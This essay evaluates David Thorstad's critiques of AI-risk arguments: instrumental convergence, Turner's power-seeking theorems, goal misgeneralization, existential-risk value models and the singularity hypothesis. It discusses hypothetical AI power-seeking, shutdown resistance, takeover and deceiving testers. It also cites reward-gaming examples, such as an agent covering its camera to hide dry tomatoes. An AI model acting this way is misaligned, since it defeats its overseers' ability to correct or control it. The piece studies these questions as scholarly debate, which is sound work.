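Thorstad's main objection in Parts 6 to 8 is to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as power, and so would pursue them. He thinks the words "and so" skip over most of the work. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the objection by separating three claims:

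- **Goal Realization:** power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. In the blog version of the argument, Thorstad wrote that Goal Realization is true even of toddlers and toads, and that Carlsmith had argued for little else.

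That is a fair description of Carlsmith's main argument for instrumental convergence. His basic reason is that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives. But he anticipated the comparison with humans. Most people don't spend their lives trying to start a billion-dollar company, because it probably wouldn't be worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He concludes that people seek power when it is easy enough to get, and that a capable AI might find it very easy to get.

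The cheque example doesn't fully answer the bank robbery example. Starting a company is unattractive because it is hard, so making it easier removes the reason not to do it. But Thorstad assumes that the robbery would be easy, and he still wouldn't do it because he cares about the people he would be robbing.

Carlsmith later agreed that instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his report. He had argued that a misaligned AI would seek power in some circumstances, but he needed to show that it would do so in the circumstances it actually meets. (A misaligned AI has goals or behaviour that its designers did not intend or that people would not want.) Whether a misaligned AI seeks power depends on all its incentives, including what it wants, what it can do, how likely it is to succeed and what it would lose by failing.

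He also pointed out that the 2021 report had discussed some of this. A company can safely hire a contractor who only wants money, as long as it pays him, keeps him away from its bank account and makes theft not worth the risk. The same approach could work with AI, but the safeguards would have to improve as the AI became more capable.

In his newer version, Carlsmith makes something close to the original argument only for an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. For an AI that couldn't take over easily, he has no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking, but he lists problems that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

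The series therefore succeeds against the argument as Carlsmith first wrote it. That version didn't show that an AI would pursue power just because power would be useful to it, and Carlsmith has accepted much of the criticism. But his new version still gives reason to worry about AI powerful enough to take over easily. The downsides of seizing power would do little to deter such an AI, and people would have to rely on its caring about them, as Thorstad cares about the bank's customers.

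People who fear such an AI doubt that it would care about people. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. A bank robber who had no feelings about anyone else and no fear of the police would have little reason to leave the money alone. Thorstad's bank example works because he does have such feelings or fears, so it isn't evidence that an AI would have them.

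### Turner's theorem

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that AI would seek power, without assuming much about its goals. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. His earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also criticised a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the future reward the agent could expect from there if it made the best choices, averaged over the rewards it might have. They prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that moves that keep more options open tend to be best. They make "tend" precise by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how many of the shuffles favour each choice.

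For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or settle in one of three other states, and each of the four states has a different reward. A patient agent will go to the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are shuffled among the states, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible arrangements, so the agent will avoid it in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

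Thorstad raises three challenges. He calls one of them premise shifting, because the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't just turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to do so. Power in the theorem is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales. The conjecture about resources would help close the gap, but Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for it.

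*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to study a similar question. Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping their desires as they are. He also finds some bias towards keeping options open, according to Thorstad, but argues that disempowering humans might not keep them open, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

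In his challenge about threat durability, Thorstad argues that a real danger should be hard to fix and that this one might be easy. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can move around but never leave, doing something harmless in each state, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. With 12 Dreamland states and the three ordinary states from the example above, the highest reward would be in Dreamland 80% of the time.

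If real agents behaved like that, people could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would realise that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, then we can't predict much about what it would do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

Dreamland is a good objection to counting states, but it doesn't affect the simpler reason to expect an AI to resist shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. That only establishes Goal Realization. It doesn't settle whether the robot would harm anyone to stay switched on.

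The most important challenge is the one Thorstad calls motivational inertness. Agents act on the values they have, and shuffling those values doesn't show what they are likely to do. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those values were swapped he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he does something terrible, without making him much more likely to do it. An agent's likely behavior depends on how it comes to have its values, and Turner's model leaves out training.

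Thorstad is right about this, but it means he also needs evidence about training. He thinks a superintelligent AI could learn, from data that is far from perfect, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That might be true, but the failure of the theorem is not evidence for it.

### How bad could the misalignment be?

The less formal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned AI systems, which will seek power. Thorstad replies that an AI could be misaligned without being dangerous. For example, an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. An AI would seek catastrophic power only if it cared far too little about humanity losing control, or cared so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

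He discusses two ways training can go wrong. The first is that developers might reward something that only roughly matches what they want. For example, one agent was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that works in training but fails in new settings. In one case, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to seek the keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

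Thorstad accepts that these failures happen, but thinks modern language models are much less likely to make such crude mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to what the argument requires, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems.

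The GPT-4o example is weak evidence, because a safe model and a dangerous one could both have given the answer Thorstad got. It shows that the model knows the right answer, but an AI can know what people want without caring about it. Thorstad himself notes that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to say so.

Watching what an AI does is more informative. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it.

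These agents sought resources because the resources were useful, so the experiment supports Goal Pursuit in a very simple setting. It isn't a clear case of misalignment, because the researchers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour, and Carlsmith thinks they probably wanted to see whether the AIs would learn to use tools. Neither this experiment nor the agent that collected keys is close to the catastrophic case, so neither refutes Thorstad's claim.

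Thorstad also expects goals to misgeneralize less as AI becomes more capable and trains in more varied environments. That is plausible, but his evidence is mainly what language models can explain, and a model that can explain why a goal is bad might still pursue it.

The lack of a catastrophic example may do little to show whether Thorstad or Carlsmith is right about much more powerful AI. On Carlsmith's newer view, a misaligned AI that couldn't take over easily might have good reasons to cooperate, so both he and Thorstad could expect such an AI not to try.

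Alignment Difficulty could be true even if no AI has yet come close to causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to catch many failures before deployment, unless an AI deceives its testers. That is a reason to doubt Soares's 90% estimate for this premise. But Carlsmith also points out that machine learning, as practised when he wrote, finds systems that perform well on some measure of behaviour without giving anyone direct control or understanding of their objectives. Thorstad accepts that even current systems are difficult to interpret, which is hard to reconcile with the one-in-a-thousand probability he gave this premise when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

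## How does the series fit with Thorstad's academic work?

Thorstad's series is about how likely an existential catastrophe is, while most of his papers on existential risk are about how much good people would do by making one less likely. In some of his models, a lower risk makes prevention more valuable.

### The value of one safer century

In *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Thorstad addresses people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He grants them totalism and expected value, and starts from a simple model he takes from Ord.

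In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also has the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the expected future is shorter. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%.

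Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may still be quite valuable. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting that century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives. But the gain can never exceed the value of one century, so a project that removes only a trillionth of the risk might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

More generous assumptions help little when the risk is high. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2% per century but only 0.5v when it is 20%. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v, because humanity would still probably die out soon.

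### When a lower estimate matters

Someone who thinks the risk is high can avoid this result by accepting the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk falls to q after this century, surviving the century is worth v/q instead of v/r. The gain from cutting this century's risk is then f × r × v/q, in which r no longer cancels.

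For example, suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, and the risk in each later century is one in 10,000. If this century's risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, the gain is about 167v. If it is one in 1,000, the gain is 1v. The table also includes the case where people remove a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed fraction. This illustration uses Thorstad's model, but the comparison is not his.

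| Later risk | What people do this century | Gain if this century's risk is 1 in 6 | Gain if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as this century | Cut the risk by 10% | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Same as this century | Remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 | 0.0006v | 0.1v |
| Falls to 1 in 10,000 | Cut the risk by 10% | 167v | 1v |
| Falls to 1 in 10,000 | Remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 | 1v | 1v |

The lower estimate reduces the value of prevention in only one row, where the risk will soon fall and people can remove a given fraction of it. That row matters because it describes what many longtermists believe. But if the risk stays the same forever, the lower estimate makes a reduction of a fixed size 167 times more valuable, because humanity has a longer future to save.

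In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calls this a "dialectical flip" and remarks that many people in the debate may have been arguing for their opponents. That could include Thorstad himself, because if he persuades readers that the risk is low in every century, he removes one of his own objections to spending money to reduce it, though he notes that a low risk might also be harder to reduce.

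### Will the risk fall?

For prevention to be astronomically valuable, the dangerous period also has to be short. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%. The cut is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

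Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how that would happen or how much it would help. Even if all countries joined together, for example, a government that now represents 5% of the world's people would represent only twenty times as many, which would give it at most twenty times as much reason to care about existential risk. He thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that.

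He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the people who fear AI and engineered pandemics blame technology, not consumption. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous, since a machine for deflecting asteroids could send one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while those who think the risk is high usually complain that societies don't.

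Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. A few colonists on Mars probably couldn't hold out against a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth.

These are good objections, but Thorstad doesn't address the argument that matters most to many people who worry about AI, which is that a powerful AI that did what people wanted might end the time of perils by managing every other risk. He mentions this idea in a footnote and says it raises too many questions to address in one paper. The omission is serious because AI accounts for more of Ord's total risk estimate than any other source.

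### The three mistakes

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that, even setting aside whether the risk will fall, longtermists overstate the value of prevention because they confuse cumulative risk with risk per century and ignore both background risk and how populations change.

His example of the confusion about cumulative risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. This reduction is larger than it sounds, because the calculation works only if it gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of surviving the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. Even that chance requires keeping the risk below about two in a million in every century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this one.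 People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have much less control over the millions of centuries that follow.

Background risk matters because saving humanity from a pandemic achieves less if something else soon kills everyone. Thorstad reworks a calculation by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. They assumed that Earth would have a population of ten billion for the next million years if humanity survived. If biological risk is 2% per century, their method gives a cost of about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

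This calculation also shows how hard it is to combine the papers with the series. In Thorstad's last version, the cost of a year of life depends only on the ratio of total risk to biological risk. With a biological risk of 0.5%, a year of life costs $1,000 if the total risk is 20%, but only $50 if the total is 1%. If the series persuaded someone to divide both risks by a hundred, the cost would stay the same.

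Thorstad objects that longtermists often ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support rather than how many will probably live there. MacAskill imagines five million groups of ten billion future people. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall, and one projection that Thorstad cites allows for only two or three more such groups, even if nothing wipes humanity out.

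Space settlement might change that, but Thorstad thinks people would settle new planets slowly. In one model, where settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction beats spending it on global health as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad gives the settlers a thousand years to fill each planet before they move on, the risk has to stay below about 0.15%.

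A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, objected that these are disputes about modelling assumptions, not mistakes in moral mathematics. The objection is mostly right, since Bostrom's arithmetic is correct and Thorstad says Bostrom's claim is misleading rather than false. But the assumptions can change the answer a thousandfold, so Thorstad is right to insist that people state them.

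### A small chance of lasting safety

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that Thorstad's corrections are far too small. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction almost impossible, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone before then, preventing a catastrophe is about 100 times less valuable than it would be if safety were certain. But if the future could contain something like 10³⁰ people, dividing by 100 barely matters. Similarly, if there is only a 1% chance that people will try to fill the available space, the expected population falls only from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸.

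The main point of this reply doesn't depend on such enormous numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls from one in six to one in 10,000 after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at one in six forever. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.8v, compared with 0.1v if the risk is certain to stay at one in six. About 94% of that 1.8v comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls.

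This is a strong reply to Thorstad because he accepts expected value for the sake of argument. He shows that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive, but to keep the value of prevention low he needs to show that the hypothesis is very improbable. A commenter on the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly complained that academic critics of longtermism such as Thorstad don't adequately consider the chance that their models are wrong. Thorstad does discuss that chance, but he argues that if longtermists have already missed three important factors, they have probably missed others, and so may not know what their efforts are worth.

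The reply is weaker where it relies on the largest numbers. A gain of 1.8v is large but not astronomical. Bentham's Bulldog gets astronomical gains from futures that are far bigger or safer, including a possible future of infinite value. If those futures count, a tiny probability of enormous value can outweigh everything else. Many philosophers call this fanaticism and reject it, and *High risk, low reward* raises the same worry about infinite value. Someone who rejects fanaticism could still accept the 1% example, since few people would ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance.

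### Why Thorstad doubts rapid self-improvement

The series and the papers overlap most on AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad (2024) disputes an assumption behind some of the best-known arguments for AI risk. This assumption, the singularity hypothesis, is that AI systems will learn to improve themselves, that the growth of their intelligence will then accelerate, and that they will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and then becomes infinite.

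Thorstad places the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders, as he does in the series, and points out that rapid growth often stops. In 1960, researchers extended the trend in population growth and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. He then gives more specific reasons to expect AI progress to slow down:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research. By the 2000s they got less than one.
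- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the remainder, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.
- **Hardware runs into physical limits.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **More computing power buys less and less.** In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady improvements.

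He thinks defenders of the hypothesis haven't overcome these problems. Bostrom, for instance, cited the regular doubling of computer power as evidence that AI could improve quickly with a constant amount of effort, but chipmakers needed about 18 times as much research to achieve a doubling in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", although he admitted that others might disagree, and some do. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but takes seriously the idea that self-improvement could soon make AI more dangerous. Thorstad's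 arguments work best against the extreme version, but an AI wouldn't need to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to threaten them.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI contributed little to its own development when Thorstad's paper came out in 2024, but it now contributes a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

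The best systems can also do AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, while those of 2023 could do only tasks that take experts seconds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that was growing exponentially. Task length is a reasonable candidate, since it has grown roughly a thousandfold in three years, but a system that can do tasks a thousand times longer isn't necessarily a thousand times more intelligent.

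Progress can accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Researchers define the returns to research effort as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the returns are exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if they are higher, it speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

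This weakens Thorstad's argument from computer chips. Chipmakers kept up their pace only by hiring more researchers and spending more money, which they could not do forever. Fully automated AI research would produce its own researchers. Thorstad is right that the problems would still get harder, but the number of researchers might grow faster than the difficulty.

His argument about bottlenecks holds up better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. Adding more researchers won't help much if they can't replace experiments with more thinking. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows yet whether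 they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some kinds of research may be hard to automate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They measure AI's abilities on an index and calculate that this would happen if every one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising.

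They also show how an acceleration could stop. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Progress might also be fast in AI research and mathematics but much slower in work whose results are harder to check.

So far, Thorstad is right that AI progress isn't feeding on itself strongly enough to cause an explosion. But he can no longer dismiss the hypothesis mainly by pointing to the extraordinary growth rates it involves. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and the question now depends on quantities that AI companies could measure.

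How fast AI improves would affect both the size of the risk and the value of reducing it. Thorstad argues that if AI improves slowly, rivals will have time to compete with any one system and people will have time to react. A rapid acceleration would leave much less time for either, which would raise the risk this century. It might also produce the kind of AI that could end the time of perils. In his model, a higher risk now and a lower risk later both make prevention more valuable.
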